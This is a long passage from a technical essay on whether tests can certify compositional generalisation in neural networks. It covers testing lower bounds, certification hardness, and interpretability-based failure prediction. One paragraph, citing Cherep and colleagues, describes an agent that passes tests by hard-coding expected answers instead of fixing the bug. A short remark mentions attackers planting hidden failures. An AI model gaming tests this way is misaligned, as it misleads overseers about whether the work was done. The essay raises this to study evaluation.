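Guarantees about every input are a different matter. Suppose an input has n yes-or-no properties, so there are 2ⁿ combinations, and we can read each one as a binary number. The tester wants to know how many of them the model gets wrong, to within M. Wu and colleagues prove that T tests are too few if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4.

No method can then succeed with a probability of two thirds for every model in the class, even if the class contains only small circuits of logic gates. The proof has five steps:

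1. Toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the model has no failures. If it lands tails, the model fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive numbers, placed at random, and nowhere else.
2. List the T inputs that the tester would try if every answer came back right. Each has a chance of about (2M + 1)/2ⁿ of lying in the block, so the chance that any of them does is at most about one quarter.
3. With a probability of about three quarters, a tester who faces the block therefore sees only right answers. A perfect model would give the same answers, so the tester makes the same estimate for both.
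4. The true number of failures is either 0 or 2M + 1, and no estimate is within M of both. An estimate of M or less is wrong whenever the block exists and the tester misses it, which has a probability of ½ × ¾ = 3/8. An estimate above M is wrong whenever the model is perfect, which has a probability of ½.
5. Averaged over these models, the tester is therefore wrong at least about 3/8 of the time. At least one of the models must produce an error that often, and 3/8 is more than the permitted one third.

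Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not help, because those answers are all correct and so give the tester no information about where the model might fail. Choosing tests at random does not help either, because the argument applies to every list of inputs that could be drawn.

The result would be obvious if models could be any function at all, but it is surprising for a faulty model this simple. The model fails on a number x exactly when a ≤ x ≤ b, where a and b are the ends of the block. A circuit can compare x with a fixed number using one AND or OR gate per digit, plus some gates that invert digits. For 40 digits, both comparisons together take little more than a hundred gates. The theorem holds even when the tests far outnumber the bits needed to describe this circuit, though we might expect about as many tests as bits to be enough to identify it.

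With n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. If M is 1,000, the condition allows T to be as large as 137 million, and that many tests cannot reliably distinguish a perfect model from one with 2,001 failures. This is consistent with the sampling formula, because 137 million random passes put the failure rate below about 2 in 100 million, which still allows some 24,000 failures. A block of 2,048 numbers that starts at a multiple of 2,048 consists of all the inputs with particular values for the first 29 properties, whatever the other 11 are.

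### When a few tests are enough

Some classes of models leave no room for a hidden block. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, each of which picks out some of the n digits of an input and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Two parity functions that pick different digits disagree on half of all inputs. This is because flipping a digit that only one of them uses changes that function's output but not the other's, so they disagree on exactly one input in each pair that differs only in that digit. A wrong parity function therefore has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests, even though the class contains 2ⁿ functions. A tester who chooses the inputs can identify the function for certain with n tests, each setting a different digit to 1 and the rest to 0.

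This works only if the model is a parity function. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, show that a small mistake about the class can greatly increase the number of tests needed. They study the smallest set of inputs with known answers such that any model in the class that gets them all right is right on every input. Their circuits use threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches some level. For some functions, the size of this set grows only as a power of n. If the class also includes circuits with one more gate, the size can grow exponentially for the same functions.

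The extra gate overrides the output whenever one particular pattern appears in t of the digits. The 2ᵗ possible patterns give 2ᵗ faulty circuits, each wrong only on inputs with its own pattern. No input contains two of the patterns, so a test can rule out at most one faulty circuit, and the tester needs at least 2ᵗ tests. t can be as large as n. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for transformers with one extra attention head (a component that gathers information from other positions in the text) and six extra numbers at each position.

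A guarantee that allows a fixed error rate needs far fewer tests, because the number of tests then grows only with the logarithm of the number of models in the class. But a fixed rate permits exponentially many wrong answers. A guarantee that allows only a modest number of wrong answers, such as n², again needs exponentially many tests. Knowledge about the class is more useful when it provides a short list of specific candidates, because a tester can then choose inputs on which they differ.

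### Rules without a depth limit

These results all assume a fixed input length, but many compositional rules can be applied repeatedly. For example, "It is not the case that" can go in front of any sentence, including one that already starts with it. Wei's standard of success therefore sets no limit on how deeply such rules can be nested. Wei argues that no score on a finite test can show that a model meets this standard, because a lookup table could give the same answers.

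Wei also makes a stronger claim, that a transformer cannot learn such rules at all, so a perfect score from one always comes from a substitute. The argument compares two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains those that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows as a power of its length. NC¹ contains those that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. The argument then runs as follows:

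- The phrases "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that", together with "true" and "false", can express any formula of Boolean logic. Whoever understands these phrases at every depth can evaluate every such formula.
- Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating these formulas is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, it lies outside TC⁰.
- Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied transformers that write out intermediate steps. They proved that, in an idealised model of learning, these transformers can reliably extend what they learn to longer inputs only for problems in TC⁰.
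- A transformer therefore cannot learn to evaluate formulas of every depth.

The second step relies on the common assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis describe the question as open, and it is not among the computer science results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of work by an OpenAI model from October 2026. Standard assumptions like this can be false. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an OpenAI system disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many claims about hard problems had relied on, and *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) treats the refutation as established.

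The third step is a weaker basis for conclusions about real models. The idealised learner sees every example up to some length and picks, from a restricted class, a transformer that fits them all, preferring simpler ones. Real training adjusts weights step by step on a sample. The theorem also shows only that, for some way of making test inputs longer than training inputs, the learner fails at infinitely many training lengths. It doesn't give a length at which any particular model fails, so a model trained on formulas up to depth 5 could still be right at depth 50.

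The limit also depends on a fixed vocabulary. Kraus and colleagues prove that it disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the problem, because the model can then label each position with its own marker, which they call a signpost. Wei replies that an unlimited vocabulary contradicts the idea of a rule built from finitely many parts. But as Kraus and colleagues point out, every real transformer has a maximum input length, so a finite set of signposts is enough. They trained small transformers on sequences of up to 30 tokens to track five objects as they changed places. With signposts, the transformers handled sequences about 1.7 times as long as those in training.

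A maximum input length also makes it less clear why a guarantee should cover unlimited depth. Wei defends unlimited depth by starting from SLOG, a benchmark that tests sentences nested up to 12 levels deep, although people rarely use more than five. Its designers wanted to measure knowledge of grammar, not to imitate human limits. Wei asks why depth 13 shouldn't count if depth 12 does. This is a good argument about what it means to know a rule, but a guarantee for a particular use can stop at the deepest expression the system will ever receive.

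Even with a limit on nesting depth, exhaustive testing can be impossible. Wei's English phrases give 12 formulas with at most one level of nesting, 302 with at most two and 182,712 with at most three, so a tester could check all of those. But there are about 67 billion with at most four levels and about 9 × 10²¹ with at most five.

Random sampling still works at five levels, but the tester must choose the distribution carefully. Fewer than one in 100 billion of these formulas have four levels or fewer. A model that failed on all the shallower formulas would almost certainly pass 300 tests drawn uniformly, so the tester should treat each depth as a separate environment. Real models can also have depth limits. Wei cites an observation that T5, after extra training on nested phrases, learned to parse them only up to the greatest depth in those examples.

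### Rare failures in trained networks

The theorems cover the worst model in a class, which training may never produce. No ordinary training procedure puts a pair of number comparisons into a model to make it fail. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier than their bounds suggest, but they did look for hidden failures in ordinary trained networks.

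The researchers trained small transformers to classify proposed sums of two binary numbers as right or wrong. During training, they also supplied the carried digits and other intermediate results. At each of three number lengths, 150 networks made no mistakes on two large checks. The researchers then tested these networks on every pair in a held-out quarter of all number pairs, using each pair's correct sum and every version of that sum with one wrong digit.

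| Length of the numbers | Networks with errors (of 150) | Median errors in those networks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 digits | 1 | 2 |
| 10 digits | 10 | 5 |
| 12 digits | 44 | 15.5 |

Nobody planted these errors, so failures that survive extensive testing occur in practice as well as in the proofs. At ten digits, no two of the ten faulty networks made a mistake on the same input. Ten well-chosen tests would have exposed all ten networks, but a tester sampling at random would need 3,010,601 tests, or 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing so. Exposing a single network with five errors, the median number, would take about 1.4 million random tests for the same chance.

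Knowing roughly where the errors were helped only a little. Most of the networks' errors were on sums that were correct or had a mistake in one of the three leading digits. Restricting the tests to such sums cut the ten-digit test set to a third of its size and kept 90% of the places where errors occurred. At twelve digits, however, one faulty network made no errors on the restricted set.

These results also support part of the objection. A network with five errors in 3.1 million inputs is wrong about once in 630,000 tries, which many users would never notice. The experiment also split the pairs of numbers at random, so it did not hold out any systematic group of combinations. When researchers hold out such a group, failures can be much more concentrated. The transformer that Willkomm and colleagues tested got every query of one form wrong, although it had learned both rules involved. A tester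 would find that failure quickly by sampling queries of that form, but would have to think of the form first.

Whether a rare failure matters depends on the use. If all 1.1 trillion combinations in the 40-digit example are equally common, a model that fails on 2,001 of them goes wrong about once in 550 million uses. That is good enough for sorting photographs or suggesting spellings, where a mistake does little harm and the user can undo it.

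Average performance is also enough when something else checks each output. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have backed up their AI-written proofs with certificates from Lean, a program that checks every step. If a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a hundred, it needs a hundred attempts on average, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. The model's failures on other problems don't affect whether this proof is correct.

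An average is not enough if one failure could kill someone, or if the same person keeps meeting the same rare combination, as the driver in the snow does. It also offers little protection against an attacker who planted the failures, because the attacker needs only one failing input and would already know which inputs fail.

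## What identical behaviour can hide

Two models that give the same output for every input can still respond differently when developers train them further, edit them or build them into other systems. So passing a test of every possible input would be enough for someone who only wanted the model's outputs, but it wouldn't show how the model would respond to these changes.

"Identical behaviour" can therefore mean two things, which arguments about compositional generalisation often confuse. In the table of ten shapes and ten colours, the multiplying and adding models agree on the 19 training pairs but compute different functions. They are observationally equivalent on the training distribution, but a single test on shape 2 with colour 2 can tell them apart. The multiplying model and a lookup table of all 100 products, however, are functionally equivalent: they compute the same function, so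 no test on the 100 pairs can tell them apart.

Even when two models give the same answers, how they compute them matters if someone changes the task. Suppose the designer decides that colour 4 should count as 7. If the multiplying model stores one number for each shape and one for each colour, changing one of these numbers corrects all ten answers for colour 4. The lookup table needs ten changes. If an engineer changes only the entry for shape 1 with colour 4, the table will still give 12 for shape 3 with colour 4, when the right answer is now 21.

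### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that hidden differences of this kind can determine whether a system is intelligent. He criticises the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words did well in short conversations. Because judges are so easy to fool, Block considers a stricter standard, the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

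Block then describes a machine that meets this standard for an hour. Its programmers list every sensible typed conversation that fits into the hour. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it. All its replies are sensible, but it only matches strings, and Block concludes that it has no intelligence of its own.

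Nobody could build this machine. If the judge can choose among a million remarks at each of ten turns, the list needs at least 10⁶⁰ conversations. This doesn't affect Block's point about what intelligence is, but it does affect what we can infer about real models. A network with a few billion weights can't store such a list, so if it converses well on many subjects, it must be using a more compact method, though we can't infer which one from its success alone.

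Block also warns against the opposite mistake. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, and argues that it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent just because their psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. So an unfamiliar mechanism inside a network doesn't prove that the network is incompetent. And a complete, carefully checked list would be an excellent system for someone who only needs correct outputs, even if it isn't intelligent.

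### Different weights, same function

Functionally equivalent models can have different parameters, which Reizinger and colleagues call parameter non-identifiability. One harmless source is that swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of 100 units has 100! such arrangements, or about 10¹⁵⁸, and ordinary training treats them all alike.

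Other differences affect fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Take a tiny model that computes y = a × b × x. With a = 2 and b = 3 it computes 6x, and with a = 1 and b = 6 it also computes 6x. Now give both versions one training step on the same new example, x = 1 with the answer 10. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, the weights change as follows:

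| | Before | After one step | New output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | a = 2, b = 3 | a = 2.12, b = 3.08 | 6.53 |
| Version 2 | a = 1, b = 6 | a = 1.24, b = 6.04 | 7.49 |

The two versions computed the same function and were trained on the same example, but they now compute different functions. With more training steps both would reach 10x, because this model has no other way to fit the example. A large network usually has many ways to fit new examples, so its starting weights can affect what it ends up learning as well as how fast it learns.

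Reizinger and colleagues support this by citing Liu and colleagues' work on flat minima, in which models with the same loss before fine-tuning differed by 10% in accuracy afterwards. This evidence is indirect, because models with equal loss can compute different functions.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks in which we can see the difference. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's position as input and returning that pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows its outputs for all inputs at once. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds the final image layer by layer.

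One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and the program made altered copies of the networks that generated them. The changes could add units and connections as well as adjust weights. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. Its picture looks identical to the original.

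The two networks differ internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden layers contain a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the output.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and changing another made it wink, but the picture was still a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

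Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, such as a separate procedure for each side of the face. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the trees behind it. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations. They contrast these with an ideal representation, which has one procedure for each regularity and keeps unrelated abilities apart.

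The trained network still looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues searched for order spread across combinations of units, when they varied many weights together in random directions, and when they used a more standard type of unit. However, they analysed only three pictures in depth, and the evolved and trained networks differ in more than the training algorithm. Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing among altered copies, which favoured networks whose alterations looked good. Symmetry also appeared early in the skull's ancestry, between steps 20 and 36, and later features built on it. Woolley and Stanley had earlier used the same evolutionary algorithm to target Picbreeder images directly, and it produced more bloated networks than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

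The experiment also has no held-out inputs, because training covered every pixel. It shows that two networks with the same outputs can respond very differently to changed weights, but not that the fractured network would do worse on novel compositions. Kumar and colleagues expect that it would, because a regularity stored separately for each context may be missing from contexts with little data. One test would be to hide part of one side of the skull during training and see whether the network fills it in from the other side.

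### Signs of fracture in large models

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent answers as evidence. GPT-3 (2020) counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues infer that these models used separate procedures where one would have been enough.

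GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Its training may have merged the procedures, or it may have included enough examples for each separate procedure to produce the right answers. Kumar and colleagues allow for both. But if wrong answers count as evidence of fracture and right answers don't count against it, no set of answers could refute the hypothesis, so testing it requires evidence from the model's internals.

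Researchers trained a transformer on moves in the board game Othello and found that it kept track of the board. A later analysis found that it did so with a large collection of narrow rules. One rule applied only after a move on a specific square when two specific neighbours were occupied. Another study found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates. These results show that a model can perform well by using many special rules, though enough of these rules may still cover every case that matters.

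Kumar and colleagues expected fractured representations to do the most damage at the frontiers of knowledge, where training data are scarce. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the AI-written proofs of new mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic have checked with Lean. Either large models are less fractured than the skull network, or fracture does less harm than Kumar and colleagues expected. They accept that more data may unify a model's representations, and leave open what would happen if a network learned to draw trillions of skulls instead of one.

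### Correct pictures without objects

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, did hold out combinations. Each input paired a picture of one coloured object on a black canvas with an instruction to move the object 6 pixels left or up. Two shapes, two colours and two instructions give eight combinations. Training used four, which together included every shape, colour and instruction. Of the other four, three differed from the nearest training combination in one respect and the last in two. An output counted as correct only if every pixel was right.

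A standard transformer, two other common networks and a model designed to separate objects got no pictures right on the combination furthest from training. The researchers' own network got 100% right on all the new combinations. It chooses a row of the input to copy for each row of the output picture, then does the same for columns.

The researchers could inspect this final copying step and compare how the network moved each pixel with how it should have. The object's pixels went to the right places, but the background pixels, which should have stayed still, typically moved about half as much as they would have under random shuffling. The network was shifting whole rows and columns, which produces the same picture as moving only the object because the background is uniformly black.

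Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that a high out-of-distribution score does not show that a model has learned reusable parts. They support this with a second task, in which networks of the same design were trained to follow instructions to rotate the object by 90 or 180 degrees. These networks did not generalise meaningfully to the new combinations, because the built-in preference for rows and columns that had solved the first task did not help with rotation.

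The conclusion holds for claims about objects, but row-shifting is still a general rule. It works for any shape and colour, which is enough for a user who only needs to shift single objects. The failure on rotation is also evidence about the design, because the researchers trained a new network for that task and did not test the first one on it.

Whether the network is functionally equivalent to one that moves objects depends on which inputs we include. On pictures with one object, the two give the same outputs. But if a picture had a second object in the same rows and the task were to move only the first upwards, the network would move both, because it shifts whole rows. The difference in method would then change the output, and an ordinary test could reveal it.

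### When internals look better than answers

Evidence from internals can also be more favourable than a model's answers. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave language models three tasks about short phrases. The first tests whether a model can tell if adding or removing an adjective preserves a sentence's truth. If a runner set a new record, the runner set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. The second requires combined inferences. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. The third tests whether a model applies the usual pattern too widely, since a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat is not.

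They tested four families of open models, each in a basic version, a version with extra training to follow instructions, and a larger version. The table gives the models' weighted F1 scores on the first task. This score balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

| Model family | Basic | Instruction-trained | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 78.0 | 18.0 | 78.5 |
| CodeLlama | 78.5 | 75.4 | 54.9 |
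| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.6 | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.5 | 29.6 | 59.8 |

The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. For the first two tasks, the probes did better than chance in every family, and their results changed little between versions. They often did best in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably represent how the phrases combine but do not reliably use this information in their answers.

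Three models scored exactly 78.49 on the first task, so they probably gave the same answers. On the second task, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33. A model would get that score by giving the same answer to every question in an evenly divided yes-or-no test, because its F1 would be 66.67 for one answer and 0 for the other, for an average of 33.33. Some of the large swings in score may therefore come from a change in a model's default answer and tell us little about how well it understands adjectives.

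The probes are limited too, because a model may not use the information they can read from its activations. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest intervening on the activations as the next step. Their models are also several generations old. The study is still a good reason not to treat a low score as proof that a model lacks the relevant representations.

### Behaviour and implementation in a generalisation bound

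A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how far a model's true error rate can exceed its error rate on the training examples. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) shows that one well-known bound combines a penalty for a model's behaviour with a penalty for how its parameters implement that behaviour.

The bound starts with a prior P, a probability distribution over parameter settings that someone chooses before seeing the data. Training leads to a second distribution Q over the same settings. For n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

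KL(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n / δ) ] / n,

where both error rates are averages over Q. The left side measures the gap between the two rates. The right side grows as training moves Q further from P, so KL(Q ‖ P) serves as the measure of complexity.

Many parameter settings can compute the same function, and they all have the same error rates. Honavar and colleagues therefore group the settings by the function k that they compute. Write π_P and π_Q for the probabilities that P and Q give to each function. Then

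KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(π_Q ‖ π_P) + average over k of KL( Q(· | k) ‖ P(· | k) ).

The first term on the right measures how much training has changed the probabilities of the functions, and the second measures how much it has favoured some implementations of a function over others.

The paper's smallest example has four parameter settings, where settings 1 and 2 compute one function and settings 3 and 4 compute another. The prior gives each setting a probability of 1/4. After training, setting 1 has a probability of 0.6 and setting 3 has 0.4. The total complexity is 0.713 nats, of which 0.020 comes from the choice of function. The other 0.693, or ln 2, comes from favouring one of the two equivalent settings for each function.

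Because the error rates depend only on the function, the bound still holds with the first term alone, and dropping the rest can only tighten it. For a layer of 100 interchangeable units, concentrating on one ordering adds ln(100!), or about 364 nats. Suppose a network makes no errors on 10,000 training examples, the choice of function adds 50 nats, and δ is 0.05. The ordinary bound then limits the true error rate to 4.1%, and the behaviour-level bound to 0.6%.

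Honavar and colleagues present this as a new reading of an existing theorem, since PAC-Bayes theory already allowed distributions over functions. Applying it to a real network requires knowing how much probability the prior assigns to each function, which is much harder to calculate than probabilities over weights. Their analysis covers only exact equivalence, and they leave nearly identical functions to later work.

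The tighter bound still gives no guarantee about novel compositions, because its "true error" is the error on the distribution that supplied the training examples. Honavar and colleagues also let two models count as equivalent if they agree almost everywhere on that distribution. By that standard, the multiplying and adding models have the same behaviour, because the other 81 pairs have probability zero. The implementation term is irrelevant to in-distribution error, but implementation can affect what happens in fine-tuning, as it did for the two versions of the 6x model.

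### Better tests or internal evidence

*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) argues that evaluators should respond to misleading scores by studying behaviour more carefully. It is mainly about agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions. Two agents may both get a program to pass every test, one by fixing the fault and the other by writing in the expected answers for the failing cases. They get the same final score, but an evaluator who reads their edits can easily tell them apart.

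On their account, a good behavioural test adds a measurement that distinguishes agents with the same score. For example, researchers can alter a shopping website's prices, ratings or prompts one at a time and record how an agent's choices change. In work by the same group, leading agents were far more sensitive than people to all three. Researchers could not have learned this from the agents' rate of successful purchases.

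This approach works for models that compute different functions, because a tester can choose inputs that produce different outputs. But the tester has to think of the right thing to vary, and the approach cannot distinguish functionally equivalent models. Cherep and colleagues regard work on internals as complementary, because a behavioural test can find a pattern and an analysis of the network can then explain how it arises. They doubt that findings about internal mechanisms translate easily into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings.

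Vegner and colleagues argue that some claims need evidence about a model's internals. They rely on a distinction from linguistics between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A model that handles new combinations correctly shows behavioural systematicity, which is a matter of performance. Representational systematicity is a competence that consists in having internal representations with reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge concerned representations, so a benchmark score alone cannot answer it.

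Vegner and colleagues also ask how much systematicity a test requires, using three levels that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner has weak systematicity if it handles new sentences whose words all appear in grammatical positions they occupied in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to clauses inside other clauses. Strong systematicity requires handling words in positions they never occupied in training, as with the hedgehog in COGS. Vegner and colleagues suspect that SCAN's random split requires only the weak level. If they are right, a score of 99.8% on that split is evidence of only weak systematicity.

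The meaning of a result depends on the test. If a model can pass without systematic representations, neither a pass nor a failure shows whether it has them. If the test requires strong systematicity, a pass is evidence for such representations, at least for those who accept Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, but confirming this requires examining the model's internals. A failure on such a test requires the same check, because the model may have the representations but not use them.

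The two positions concern different claims, so they conflict less than they appear to. A claim that a network represents objects or understands adjectives is about its internals and needs internal evidence. A certificate for a model that nobody will change is a claim about outputs, so two functionally equivalent models deserve the same certificate. If developers plan to fine-tune the model, they can test the new version directly, but they will need to retest after every change. For a certificate about outputs, internal evidence is useful if it helps predict what a model will do on untried combinations, and researchers can check those predictions by experiment.

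## Predicting failures from a model's internals

Researchers can record what happens inside a network while it processes familiar inputs. If they can use those records to predict how the network will handle new combinations, testers can look for likely failures without trying every combination. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. Some predictions are based on activations, and others on attention patterns, which show how much weight each attention head in a transformer gives to each earlier token. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to carry out a particular task.

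### Two rules for brackets

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* covers 270 small transformers that check brackets, as well as the 79 that turn statements into questions. Each of the 270 reads a string of up to 40 round brackets and labels it true or false. Two rules fit the training data:

- the counting rule: a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones;
- the nesting rule: a string is true if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point along the way.

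Every training string satisfies both rules or neither. For example, "(())" is true under both and "())" is false under both. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but close a bracket before opening it. Some training strings have one of these properties, but none have both. All the test strings are true under the counting rule and false under the nesting rule. The researchers treat the nesting rule as correct, so a network's OOD accuracy is the share of test strings that it labels false.

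The networks differed in their number of layers and heads, random seed and weight decay (a setting that shrinks weights during training). All of them reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy. On the out-of-distribution strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, used only the first bracket and answered "true" if it was an opening one.

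These 18 networks cannot have used the first-bracket rule on familiar strings, because that rule gets half of the false ones wrong. The researchers suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. A tester who studied only familiar strings could not have detected the rule from the networks' answers.

The bracket results only partly support the view that a network either follows a rule or does not. Only 53% of the networks settled at OOD accuracies of at most 20% or at least 80%, and the three-layer networks varied greatly.

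### How well attention predicts the rule

The networks give their answer at a marker that ends the string, so the researchers looked at how much each head attends from that marker to each position. In "())(", the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones only at the third position. A head that attends more to such positions than to all the others, or less, is tracking what the nesting rule depends on. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it separates the two kinds of position in this way on at least 80% of the strings that contain both.

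For the question task, they looked for a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary verb, such as "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". In both tasks, they identified the heads using only familiar inputs, then checked whether networks with such a head followed the hierarchical rule on new inputs.

| | Brackets | Questions (79 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with the head that follow the hierarchical rule | 96% | 76% |
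| Networks following the hierarchical rule that have the head | 68% | 85% |
| AUROC on held-out networks | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The AUROC is the chance that the forecast ranks a network from the hierarchical cluster above one from outside it. The AUROC for brackets covers all 270 networks, while the two percentages cover only the 180 with two or three layers.

The figure of 76% is less impressive than it looks. Since 59 of the 79 networks had the head, the percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 followed the hierarchical rule, so predicting that rule for every network would have been right about 67% of the time. The figure of 96% is much stronger. However, a network counts as following the nesting rule if it labels more than half of the OOD strings false, so it could match the forecast and still get 40% of the new strings wrong.

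Training settings sometimes predicted the networks' behaviour better than their internals did. On held-out bracket networks, a forecast based only on the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay had an AUROC of 0.95. This fell to 0.54, close to guessing, when the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay not found in the networks used to fit the forecast. The forecast from hierarchical heads fell only to 0.73, and one from general attention statistics fell from 0.88 to 0.75. Internals were therefore most useful for networks trained in an unfamiliar way, although forecasts for those networks were less accurate.

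### Predicting a rule without causing it

A head can predict the nesting rule without helping to carry it out. To test whether the hierarchical heads help, the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which removes any attention pattern. If the hierarchical heads carry out the rule, out-of-distribution accuracy should fall.

The intervention did make networks follow the nesting rule less often if they had heads that consistently attend to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. But most hierarchical heads were a different type, called sign-matching heads. These attend to such positions only if closing brackets also outnumber opening ones in the whole string, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Networks with sign-matching heads followed the rule *more* often after the intervention. This attention pattern was a good sign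 that a network would follow the rule, even though it made the network do so less often.

This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they used behaviour on familiar strings instead, the intervention tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types of head. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured the violations on new ones. In the question task, removing the patterns changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point.

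The same intervention reduced the bracket networks' in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A component can therefore have little effect on accuracy for familiar data but a large effect on accuracy for new combinations.

Causal evidence predicted failures better in work by Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their tasks, the model must say whether a price lies between two limits. They first find the activations that carry an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They then give the model an unfamiliar version of the question, for example with lira in place of dollars, and copy those activations into its runs on familiar questions. If those runs then produce the answer the model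 gave to the unfamiliar question, the model probably worked out that answer in its usual way, so the answer is more likely to be right.

Across five tasks, the method improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, including the model's own confidence. However, it has to run the model on every new input, so it can flag a doubtful answer once someone asks the question but can't forecast failures on combinations that nobody has tried.

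### Angles between concepts

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, try to make such a forecast from the parts alone. They assume that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in its activation space. A network usually has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. When two features with similar directions are active together, it may be hard for the network to separate their contributions. In theory, a perfect decoder can do this if few features are active and there is no noise, but Lu and colleagues hypothesise that real models do it less well.

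They measure the overlap of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign. It is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions along the same line. For a combination that involves n directions a₁ to aₙ, the interference score is

max over i of (1/n) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where the sum runs over every j other than i. Suppose three directions have overlaps of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The first direction has a total overlap of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 with the others, the second has 0.7 and the third has 0.3. The score is the largest total divided by three, or 0.27.

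Lu and colleagues first tried this on small transformers trained on SCAN commands. Higher scores went with more errors, but the correlations for individual commands were weak (−0.04 to −0.28). In 11 of 13 settings, they were still stronger than the correlations with how often words or word pairs occurred in training.

In another test, researchers trained 75 networks on identical data with different random seeds. For each network, they ranked all 75 sets of scores from worst to best at predicting its failures. The network's own scores ranked 42nd on average, where chance is 38th. This advantage is statistically significant but small, so the scores seem mostly to capture difficulties shared by networks trained on the same data.

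### Two-step questions and ten languages

The main test on language models uses two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. Lu and colleagues recorded activations for "author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell" separately, computed the score from these, then checked whether the model could answer the combined question. They kept only questions for which the model answered both halves correctly.

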